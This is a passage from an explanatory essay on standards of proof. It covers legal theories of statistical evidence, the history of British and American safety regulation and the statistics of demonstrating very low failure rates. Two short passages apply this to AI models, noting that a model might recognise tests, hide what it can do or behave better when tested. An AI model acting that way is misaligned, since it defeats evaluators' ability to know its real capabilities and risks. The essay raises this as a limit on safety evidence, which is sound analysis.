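One explanation is that the market share is not enough evidence, whatever probability it supports. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence for it. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Cohen gave the example of a prosecutor with a great deal of incriminating evidence against someone who has an unshakeable alibi, where the weight is high but the probability of guilt is low. In the bus and rodeo cases, the probability is high but the weight is low, because the only evidence is a single statistic.

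Cohen proposed judging proof by how many challenges a claim has survived. Suppose the police find a stranger near a burgled house late at night with a stolen object. Someone in that position is normally the thief. The defence replies that the accused found the object in the street, and the prosecution then shows that it could not have been lying there. On Cohen's theory, the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt if its reasoning survives every challenge of this kind. A claim based only on market share has not survived any such challenge. In practice, challenges rarely end so clearly. Jurors may be only fairly sure that the object was never in the street, and then they need degrees of confidence again.

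Dale Nance, another law professor, offers a more practical test. Courts should expect all the evidence a conscientious investigation would produce. Mrs Brown's lawyers could have asked both companies for timetables and drivers' records, or looked for paint on her clothes. If they did not try, she should lose, and that rule gives future claimants a reason to investigate.

But even if they did all this and found nothing, most people would still hesitate to hold Blue Bus liable. In Nesson's yard, there is nothing more to find. Courts also accept the testimony of a lone eyewitness, though it too is a single item of evidence. So courts have good reason to require reasonably complete evidence, but this requirement does not explain why they prefer the witness to the statistic.

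### Causes, luck and sensitivity

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, thought that the statistic lacks a causal connection with the event. In her version, a taxi causes an accident in a town where six out of ten taxis belong to a company whose cabs are all red. If a witness says the cab looked red, the cab being red would explain why it looked that way. If the company's drivers had been at a drunken party that evening, the party would help to explain the accident. But the company's share of the town's cabs neither caused one of its cabs to be at the accident nor resulted from it being there.

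Statistics can have the right connection too, so the distinction is not between numbers and testimony. Thomson gives the example of an employer whose workforce differs sharply in racial make-up from the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both that difference and the employer's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

Thomson cared about causes because she thought a verdict should not be right only by luck. In another of her examples, two men independently shoot at the same person, one with 95 pellets and the other with five, and a single pellet kills the victim. It is 95% probable that the first man fired it. If a jury convicts him of murder on that basis and he did fire it, the jury was right only by luck. Thomson thought that a just verdict needs something that guarantees its truth. For example, if a cab looked red to a witness because it was red, its redness provides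 that guarantee.

Martin Smith objects that if a witness is lying, the bus's colour did not cause the testimony, yet a court with no reason to suspect a lie is still entitled to believe it. Thomson has a partial answer, because she did not require jurors to be certain that they have a guarantee. In a civil case, they need only think it more likely than not that the facts before them guarantee liability. Unlike a market share, an unchallenged witness's testimony can meet that condition.

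Enoch and his co-authors, two philosophers and a law professor, replace the causal test with a test of whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. If the bus had not belonged to Blue Bus, the witness would probably not have said it did, and a court relying on the witness would not have found Blue Bus liable. But Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the town's buses, so a court relying on that figure would have reached the same verdict.

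They find the same pattern in lotteries. Someone who holds one of a million tickets does not know, after the draw but before hearing the result, that it has lost. Suppose someone else holds one of a thousand tickets and sees different winning numbers in a newspaper. Even if misprints are common enough to leave a one in a million chance that this ticket won, most people would say that its owner knows it lost. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed other numbers, but the odds of the lottery would have been the same.

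Surprisingly, Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a legal system for their children. One convicts people only when it knows that they are guilty, but the other convicts fewer innocent people. They think it would be a kind of fetishism to choose the first, a charge that they take up again in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*

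They defend the courts' reluctance with an argument about incentives instead. Suppose John is outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If 98% of the spectators are gatecrashers and courts convict on that basis, they will convict him even if he pays, so the law gives him no reason to pay. Similarly, a prisoner in Nesson's yard would gain nothing by refusing to join the attack. They admit that incentives are more complicated for companies, but under a market-share rule, Blue Bus would pay for every accident in which nobody identified the bus, including those that Red Bus caused, and Red Bus would pay for none of them.

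Smith rejects sensitivity as a standard of proof, using a counterexample. Looters carry 99 stolen televisions out of a shop, and one customer carries out a television that he paid for. The police stop Joe, who has a television from the shop and no receipt. Suppose Joe is an opportunist who would have gone home without a television if he had not stolen one. The evidence against him is then sensitive, because it would not exist if he were innocent, but it would still be wrong to convict him on it. Worse, the court cannot know whether the evidence is sensitive until it has decided whether Joe is a thief.

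This is a serious objection to asking jurors to assess sensitivity case by case. It is a weaker objection to the incentive argument, which concerns the kinds of evidence that courts should generally accept. A rule that ignored crowd statistics would still give most spectators a reason to buy tickets. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) also defend their account against the law professor Michael Pardo, who thinks courts should care about safety, which roughly means that a verdict could not easily have been wrong.

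### Mistakes that need an explanation

Smith's own proposal relies on a difference between two kinds of mistake. If the eyewitness was wrong about the bus, something must explain the error. Perhaps she was lying, or another company had copied the Blue Bus logo. If the market share pointed to the wrong company, the error needs no explanation, because 30% of the buses belonged to someone else and this happened to be one of them.

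Smith says evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim being false would require more explanation than the claim being true. The testimony gives normic support to the claim against Blue Bus, but the market share does not. The rodeo and prison statistics and those against Joe also fail to give normic support. Unlike sensitivity, normic support depends only on the evidence before the court, so jurors can assess it without first deciding who is guilty.

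The drawback is that a court may have to prefer the less accurate evidence. In Smith's version of the case, Blue Bus owns 90% of the buses, and he doubts that an ordinary witness is 90% reliable. Enoch and colleagues ask why the law should especially want to avoid mistakes that need no explanation, since they harm the losing party as much as other mistakes do.

The choice is harder with DNA evidence. Police sometimes find a suspect only by searching a database for a matching profile, and the match may be almost the entire case. Smith treats such matches like the other statistics. Some American appeal courts have accepted them as enough for a conviction, and a Missouri judge mentioned odds of one in a quintillion that someone else had left the material. A legal system that adopted Smith's standard might have to give up those convictions even though the risk of error was tiny.

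The philosopher Sarah Moss also thinks verdicts should rest on knowledge, but she holds that people can know probabilities as well as facts. She argues that a civil court must be at least 50% confident of liability, and that this confidence must count as knowledge. To know something, a person must rule out the relevant alternatives. The market share does not rule out the possibility that the bus belonged to the other company, or that it was less likely than the average bus to belong to Blue Bus, perhaps because Red Bus runs most of the services on that street.

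Testimony does not exclude every alternative either, since the witness could be lying. Moss therefore needs to say when a possibility becomes relevant. A natural answer is that a lie becomes relevant once someone gives a reason to suspect one, for instance in cross-examination. That describes trials well, but it still depends heavily on what counts as "relevant", just as the courts' standard depended on what counts as "reasonable".

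Ronald Allen and Pardo, both law professors, avoid thresholds. Under their theory of relative plausibility, jurors compare the explanations the two sides offer. In a civil case, the claimant wins if the best explanation of the evidence includes every element of the claim. A criminal conviction requires a plausible explanation that involves guilt and no plausible one that involves innocence. Because jurors compare whole explanations, they never have to multiply the probabilities of separate elements.

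If a witness says the bus was blue, the story that it belonged to Blue Bus explains her testimony better than the Red Bus story does. If the only evidence is that Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses, neither story is the better explanation, because neither explains that share. This gives the usual verdict that the share alone is not proof, but only if plausibility excludes background odds. A juror might reasonably find the Blue Bus story more plausible because the town has more of its buses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory leaves the criteria for plausibility largely unanalysed. It adds that the best available explanation may still be a bad one, and that jurors who compare stories as wholes may hide their prejudices, even from themselves.

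### The case for trusting the number

Defenders of numerical standards can reply that the courts are wrong about these cases. The philosopher David Papineau thinks the preference for traditional evidence over statistics is an unwarranted bias. Psychologists have shown that eyewitnesses are often unreliable and easy to influence. If a statistic would produce fewer mistakes than a witness, a court that refuses to use it exposes more people to false verdicts. Hedden and Colyvan, among others, doubt that reactions to invented cases are a good guide to real ones.

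Real courts do sometimes rely on statistics. In 1980 a Michigan court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with its logo, because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. The logo connects this particular truck with Hertz, so the case is an imperfect counterexample. In the same year a Californian court used market shares to assign liability among companies that had sold a drug that caused cancer, because nobody could tell which company's drug was involved in the claimant's case. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* uses lawsuits over harmful substances to argue that courts have no general rule against basing liability on statistics.

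*Legal proof and statistical conjunctions* raises a further puzzle. Suppose Blue Bus owns most of the town's buses, runs nearly all the services on the street where Mrs Brown was hit and has by far the worst accident record. None of these facts is about the bus that hit her. But as different kinds of statistics accumulate, it becomes harder to believe that a court must ignore them all.

Critics often respond that a statistic depends on an arbitrary choice of group, called the reference class. Blue Bus might own 70% of the buses in town but only 20% of those on that street or at that hour. This is a good reason to doubt a carelessly chosen figure, but the legal scholar Mike Redmayne pointed out that witness testimony has the same problem. A court can compare a witness with all witnesses, with nervous ones or with those who give detailed descriptions, and each group may have a different record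 of accuracy.

Other defenders of probability accept the usual verdicts and try to explain them with likelihood ratios. Suppose jurors start at even odds between the two companies. The witness is right 70% of the time about either company's buses, so her testimony has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or 7/3, and raises the probability for Blue Bus to 70%. If the jurors already know Blue Bus's market share, they start at 70%, and hearing the figure in court changes nothing, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The probability ends at 70% in both cases, but only the witness's testimony changed it, so a court could require evidence with a likelihood ratio well above 1.

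The law professor Christian Dahlman's criticism of this solution suggests that it depends on what the jurors knew beforehand. Suppose they know that one company owns 70% of the buses and the other owns 30%, but not which is which. They again start at even odds. A bus from the larger company is more likely to have hit Mrs Brown, so learning that Blue Bus is the larger company has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, the same as the testimony. The philosopher Marcello Di Bello concludes that the likelihood ratio in the rodeo and prison cases is unknown because it varies with the background information. Urbaniak disputes that argument but agrees that a simple threshold is inadequate, and he has tried to define the completeness of evidence in terms of probability.

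The probabilists are right that the puzzles do not show that numbers are useless or that witnesses are more accurate. But as their opponents argue, a court needs to know more about the evidence than a single number, such as 70%, can convey.

### Probability and tracking

Thomson, Enoch and his co-authors, Smith and Moss all distinguish how probable a claim is from whether the evidence for it tracks the particular case. A witness's report depends, however imperfectly, on which bus was there, whereas a bus company's market share is the same whichever bus was there. A poor witness may therefore track the event but leave the claim improbable, while a statistic may make the claim very probable without tracking the event.

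How much tracking matters depends on the decision. Enoch and colleagues point out that a delicatessen's poor record is a good reason to avoid its sandwiches, and that nobody objects to using statistics for some decisions about precautions. Avoiding the sandwiches doesn't require proof that today's are bad. A verdict is different because it blames a particular defendant, and because people need to know that obeying the law will protect them.

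The same distinction applies to evidence about an AI model. A record of similar models rarely causing harm may be a good reason to think harm unlikely, but that record would be the same whether or not the new model is dangerous. Tests of the new model can give different results if it is dangerous, unless it recognises the tests and hides what it can do. A regulator who accepted the record alone would also give the developer little reason to make the new model safe.

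## How safety regulators set the standard and the burden, 1949 to 2009

A safety regulator has to judge what might happen in a mine or a reactor, whereas a criminal court judges what has already happened. The company that runs the mine or reactor also usually knows far more about it than the regulator does. Nearly all British and American regulators have responded by making the company prove its case, but they differ much more on how strong the proof must be.

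### Gross disproportion

Britain's general standard comes from a lawsuit over a death in a coal mine. The side of an underground road collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. According to the legal advice charity CASCAIDr (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable".

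In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh a risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. He also said that the owner must make this comparison before any accident.

Suppose a barrier would last 20 years and, in each year, remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death. On average it would prevent 0.02 deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, which is close to the figure British officials use, the barrier is worth £40,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it at any higher cost. But if a cost counts as grossly disproportionate only above three times the benefit, the owner must pay up to £120,000. If the multiple is ten, the owner must pay up to £400,000. The courts have never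 fixed the multiple. In the 1980s British nuclear inspectors suggested up to three for risks to workers, and between two and ten for risks to the public.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the duty to employers generally, and safety engineers now call it keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Prosecutors normally have to prove every part of a crime, but an employer prosecuted under the Act must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it could not reasonably have done more. The Court of Appeal accepted this reversed burden in 2002, partly because employers know best what precautions were open to them. An employer who kept no record of considering a precaution will find it hard to prove that the precaution was unreasonable. The duty and the reversed burden are both still law.

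### Limits on tolerable risk

The *Edwards* test sets no upper limit on risk, so in principle an owner could leave a very high risk in place if reducing it cost enough. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set a limit in 1988, after a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, and in 2001 it extended the approach to workplace hazards in general.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as normally intolerable for a worker, and one above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable and does not usually require further reductions. Between these limits, the owner must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For a single accident that kills 50 or more people, the HSE suggested an upper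 limit of 1 in 5,000 per year.

Like Buffon, the HSE based its limits on risks people already faced. It took the workers' ceiling from the most dangerous ordinary jobs and justified the floor by comparing it with the everyday risk of dying. Gibbon's objection that people may live with a risk without having accepted it applies to the HSE too. The HSE has a better reply than Buffon did, because it treats a tolerable risk as one that people put up with in return for some benefit and expect somebody to control and reduce where possible, not as one they may ignore.

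These figures are risk thresholds and don't specify how confident anyone must be that a plant meets them. HSE guidance requires more cautious assumptions when there is less evidence. It also requires precautions against plausible serious harm, even if nobody can say how likely that harm is. The guidance gives no percentage for the confidence required.

### Piper Alpha

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 people.

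A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found such inspections too superficial to test whether a platform was safe. He also thought the existing rules focused too much on particular pieces of equipment. A company could satisfy every rule without considering how a fire in one part of the platform might spread or cut off the escape routes.

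Cullen's 1990 report recommended that every operator write a safety case for its installation and submit it to the regulator. The operator would have to identify the major hazards and show that it had controlled them. Cullen thought companies should do this mainly to assure themselves that their operations were safe. He also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety to the HSE from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production too. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations.

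Nobody may operate an installation in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Parliament approved regulations establishing this rule in 1992, and ministers have since replaced them twice without changing the principle. The operator must now present enough evidence to convince the regulator, whereas before Piper Alpha an inspector had to find something wrong.

### Reasonable assurance at Oyster Creek

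The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor if it has "reasonable assurance" that the plant will protect the public adequately. The phrase sounds like moral certainty. In a dispute over the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, opponents asked the NRC to define the phrase numerically.

A steel shell about 100 feet tall surrounded the reactor to contain radioactive material in an accident. In the 1980s the plant's owner discovered that leaking water had soaked a bed of sand around the base of the shell and badly corroded the steel. The owner removed the sand and coated the metal with epoxy. In 2005 a later owner, AmerGen, applied to run the plant for another 20 years and eventually promised to measure the shell's thickness every four years. Six citizens' groups argued that this was not often enough, and that reasonable assurance required a 95% confidence interval for the thickness.

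Three judges of the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board rejected that argument in their *Initial Decision* (2007). They wrote that reasonable assurance is "not susceptible to formalistic quantification or mechanistic application" and depends on technical judgement in each case. The NRC's commissioners agreed in their *Memorandum and Order* of April 2009, saying that reasonable assurance does not mean 95% confidence or any other percentage. AmerGen, they said, only had to show by a preponderance of the evidence that it complied with the regulations.

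AmerGen had to prove its claim by a preponderance of the evidence, the American name for the balance of probabilities. The claim was cautious, though the standard of proof looks weak for a nuclear reactor. The shell had to withstand twice the stress of an imagined accident in which an earthquake strikes while the cavity above the shell is full of water and the pressure inside has dropped. Engineers had calculated that this required an average thickness of 0.736 inches. The thinnest patch averaged 0.800 inches, which left a margin of 0.064 inches. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board expected no more corrosion, but it calculated that even at the highest likely rate, 0.0035 inches a year, the shell would lose only 0.014 inches between measurements, less than a quarter of the margin.

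A generous margin can make up for a modest standard of proof, provided that the margin is right. The groups tried to challenge the margin by citing a study of the shell that Sandia National Laboratories had done for the NRC. The study used a less favourable assumption about buckling, and the groups argued from this that the average thickness should be at least 0.844 inches, more than the thinnest patch had. The board refused to hear the argument because the disputed assumption dated from the early 1990s and the groups had raised it too late, so it never had to decide whether they were right. They may well have been wrong, since Sandia's model found that the shell could bear 2.15 times the stress.

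The ruling also shows how a burden of proof can move during a case. AmerGen had the ultimate burden, but anyone who raised a specific objection first had to produce enough evidence to make it credible. The groups' expert pointed out that a trough for catching leaks had deteriorated in the past. The NRC replied that this did not show the trough would deteriorate again, so AmerGen did not have to answer the objection. The challenger therefore lost on a point where neither side had much evidence. AmerGen presented 15 witnesses and the NRC's staff five, while the groups could offer one.

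After the hearing, during the plant's 2008 refuelling, a coating meant to keep water away from the shell partly peeled off, and water reached four of the ten bays around the shell's base. Workers had left a drain valve closed, and two of the five tubes for detecting leaks had come loose. Some of the epoxy had blistered. One commissioner, Gregory Jaczko, noted that workers had found the water only by chance, and he wanted a full inspection in 2010 instead of 2012. The majority answered that very little metal had corroded and that the groups had not shown a significant safety problem.

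Jaczko had the better argument about the evidence. The board had relied partly on testimony that the company's precautions would keep the shell dry, and the company had just failed to carry them out. The majority could still reasonably believe that the margin was large enough, but they had less reason to trust the precautions. A federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld the licence in *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), saying it would not second-guess the agency's technical decisions. The NRC therefore decides both what reasonable assurance means and whether a company has provided it.

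Power Magazine reported in July 2026 that a proposed overhaul of American reactor licensing would keep the phrase as the basis for safety findings. In October the NRC gave applicants another way to show that a design is safe, by relying on an earlier authorization from the Department of Energy or the Department of War.

American plants have had to keep radiation doses below fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable", a requirement similar to the British duty. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a larger change, dropping the second requirement, which it said can add costs "without a measurable safety benefit". According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency considers the dose limits enough for reasonable assurance. It has nevertheless kept the scientific model in which risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. If that model is right, a plant that meets the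 limits could skip cheap and useful precautions, which British law would not allow.

### Reasonable certainty of no harm

The wording of American food law is even closer to moral certainty. A 1958 law requires a company to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new food additive is safe before using it. The FDA's regulations define "safe" as a "reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that the substance is not harmful when used as intended. They add that nobody can establish absolute harmlessness with complete certainty, much as Shaw had told his jury about guilt.

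The company has the burden of proof, and the FDA must refuse permission if the data do not establish safety. Since animal tests cannot settle what is safe for people, the agency normally allows people no more than a hundredth of the highest dose that did not harm animals. In 1996 Congress required regulators to add another tenfold margin for pesticide residues to protect children, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. A company with limited evidence can therefore sometimes get permission, but for a much smaller dose.

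The burden of proof has not always worked as the law intended. In 1970 the FDA decided that it could no longer presume brominated vegetable oil, an ingredient in some soft drinks, to be safe. Companies were supposed to supply the missing evidence, but the lack of it favoured them, because the FDA allowed limited use while it waited for more studies and did not withdraw permission until 2024.

The standard also depends on which scientists must be reasonably certain. The 1958 law exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe, and a company may reach that conclusion with experts it has hired, without telling the FDA. Pascal criticised a similar practice, in which people looked for a theologian willing to give them permission. In March 2025 the US health secretary told the FDA to explore ending this self-certification by companies.

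### One in a billion

Civil aviation regulators first stated their standard in words and later added a number. A manufacturer of large airliners must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that any failure that would prevent a safe landing is "extremely improbable". Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that this usually means nobody expects the failure to happen in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Official guidance since the 1980s has put the probability at about one in a billion per hour of flight.

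The number came from accident records. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these were due to failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

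1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

An aircraft type that flies 60 million hours in total has about a 6% chance of ever suffering a particular failure with this probability, which fits the description in words. But if 100 different failures were possible, all exactly at the limit, we should expect six accidents. The target for each failure makes sense only if the list of possible failures is complete and not much longer than regulators assumed.

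Whether testing could ever demonstrate such a small rate is a separate question. Manufacturers mostly calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts. Regulators also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, however small the calculated probability. The FAA confirmed both requirements when it revised its rules in 2024.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern airliner has crashed because engineers failed to build a system to its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the accidents to earlier mistakes about what the system should do or what could go wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly correct the problem, so it had rated such a malfunction in normal flight as "major", two grades below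 catastrophic, and the one-in-a-billion target never applied. The FAA had also left much of the checking to Boeing employees, as American law allows.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft in service since 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft only a few years earlier, on behalf of the Ministry of Defence.

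The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the disaster for the government, published his report in October 2009. He concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. Instead, the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and another 30% were "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that the company had not made this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, endorsed the work without properly checking it.

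Thirty years of flying was some evidence that the Nimrod was safe, but the people preparing its safety case were supposed to look for dangers that the record might have missed. People who are sure they will find no danger are likely to report none whether or not it is there, so their clean result has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence of safety.

The ministry was rightly required, at least formally, to show that its own aircraft was safe. But its project team also decided whether the safety case was good enough, and the team wanted the aircraft to keep flying. A burden of proof has little effect unless someone is willing to rule that it has not been met. Cullen had wanted companies to assure themselves that they were safe, but he had also given the HSE the power to keep a platform shut.

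Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for dangers instead of arguing for a conclusion. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. They call the underlying problem "paper safety" and trace it to safety cases that merely confirm what an organisation already believes. The ministry did change who does the judging by setting up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, a regulator separate from the teams that buy and maintain its aircraft.

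## How much evidence a very small risk claim needs, from 1993

The Nimrod flew for 30 years, which a very dangerous aircraft probably would not have done. When a record contains no failures, a short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still believable.

Suppose that a reactor's emergency shutdown system has the same probability p of failing each time it has to act, and that one trial does not affect another. It passes a single trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At some failure rate, such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

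(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The statisticians' rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure, so a claim of less than 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 such trials. For 99% confidence in the same claim, *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives a figure of 4,602.

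The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would pass the test less than 5% of the time. How confident a reviewer should be in the system after it passes also depends on the reviewer's prior. A reviewer who first treated every failure rate as equally likely would end up about 95% confident that the system meets the limit, but one with good reason to expect a bad system should be less confident.

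The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure. An AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test breaks the first assumption, and more trials of the same kind would not fix this.

### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

By the same rule, demonstrating the airliner target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Two papers published in 1993 examined whether engineers could demonstrate it more quickly.

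In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once in ten billion hours. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

Some engineers hoped to save time by fixing each bug as it appeared, recording how rare failures became, and extrapolating the trend. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug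 ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Direct testing can work for a system that acts rarely and runs quickly. If a program handles one input a day in service and testers can run ten a second, the wait for a failure drops from over a million years to about 16 months. Flight-control software already handles ten or more inputs a second in service, so testers can do little to speed up the tests.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using a prior that represents almost complete ignorance. If a program has run for t hours without failing, its chance of running for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). It therefore has an even chance of running for another t hours, so it must run for a billion hours without failing in testing to have an even chance of running for a billion more.

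A reviewer may have reasons besides testing to trust the program, but nearly all of the reviewer's confidence would have to come from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants to conclude that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. That person must essentially believe the conclusion before the test begins.

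A developer's good record does not justify such a strong belief. If a method has succeeded on all n of its previous products and nobody knows anything else about it, its chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

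Very reliable software does exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew how reliable the switches were because a great many had been in use. A regulator has no such record when deciding whether to approve the first unit of a new system.

### What residual doubt adds

The Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a much more modest claim. In the early 1990s its designers wanted to show that the software in its main protection system would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. After reviewing the rest of the plant's safety case, they found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the software on the basis of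 the 1 in 1,000 figure, and tests run after they licensed the reactor supported that figure with high confidence.

Bishop and colleagues noticed that nobody had said how confident the regulators needed to be, or what to do about the remaining doubt. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident the risk was at most 1 in 10,000, they could safely assume it was at most 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this reasoning is valid.

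Suppose an expert is 1 − x confident that the chance of failure is at most y, and will say nothing about what happens if that is wrong. The residual doubt is x. In the worst case consistent with this statement, the chance of failure is exactly y if the claim is true, and failure is certain if it is false. The overall chance of failure is then:

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + (1 − x)y

As in the AI developer's example, 95% confidence in a risk of 0.1% gives a bound of about 5.1%. At 99% confidence the bound falls to 1.1%, and at 99.9% it falls to 0.2%.

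To guarantee an overall risk of 0.1%, the expert has to claim a risk below 0.1% and be very sure of it. If the claim is 0.05%, the doubt x must satisfy x + (1 − x) × 0.0005 = 0.001, so x is about 0.0005 and the expert needs 99.95% confidence. The reasoning at Sizewell would have needed 99.91% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure. Even a claim of zero risk would need 99.9% confidence, because the bound can never be smaller than the doubt.

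In this worst case, guaranteeing a one-in-a-billion risk requires the chance that the whole argument is wrong to be less than one in a billion. No one could honestly claim that much confidence in a safety case for a complex system.

One of the paper's authors chaired a group advising Britain's nuclear regulator. The group discussed adding a duty to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" to the existing duty on risk. This would have made companies gather more evidence whenever the effort was reasonable, even if their best estimate of the risk was already low enough. Nobody had adopted the idea by the time Bishop and colleagues wrote.

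### When the worst case is too harsh

The bound assumes that failure is certain if the claim is false, but a claim can be only slightly wrong. If an engineer claims a failure rate below 0.1% and the true rate is 0.2%, the consequences may hardly differ. A backup system can also limit the harm, as the hardware did at Sizewell. A developer who can show that the risk would be no more than 2% if the main argument failed may use 2% instead of 100% in the bound. But the 2% figure needs a separate argument that does not rely on the reasoning assumed to have failed.

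Even a little successful operation also makes the worst case less severe, because a system that has worked once is not certain to fail. Bishop and colleagues calculated the worst possible overall failure rate for an expert who claims 0.05% and then sees a series of trials without a failure.

| Clean trials | 90% confident at the start | 95% confident at the start | 99% confident at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
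| 0 | 10.05% | 5.05% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.23% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.09% | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The bound falls quickly because a very bad system would probably have failed already. An expert who starts 95% confident needs only about 50 trials without a failure to bring the overall risk below 0.1%, far fewer than the 3,000 the rule of three requires for a 0.1% limit. Most of the assurance comes from the expert's initial confidence, and the calculation cannot show whether that confidence was justified.

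The bound never falls below the original 0.05%, however many clean trials the expert sees, because the expert has not said how likely a smaller risk is. It can fall further if the expert also gives some probability that the system has no faults. With 99% confidence in the original claim and a 50% chance of no faults, 1,000 clean trials bring the bound to about 0.02%. An engineer might defend such a belief about a short program with a mathematical proof of correctness, but it would be very hard to defend about a frontier AI model.

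Some systems can be tested realistically only in service. Strigini (2023) explained in a talk that as a system accumulates safe operation, it cannot be very bad even if its safety case was wrong, so the conservative estimate of its risk moves towards the original claim. On this view, the people exposed first bear the greatest risk, which is a reason to begin with limited use.

### Flawed arguments about particle colliders

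Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied the same structure to disasters that could kill billions of people. They call the catastrophe X and the statement that the safety argument is sound A, and write ¬A for "the argument is unsound". The overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

A scientific report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose it puts this at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

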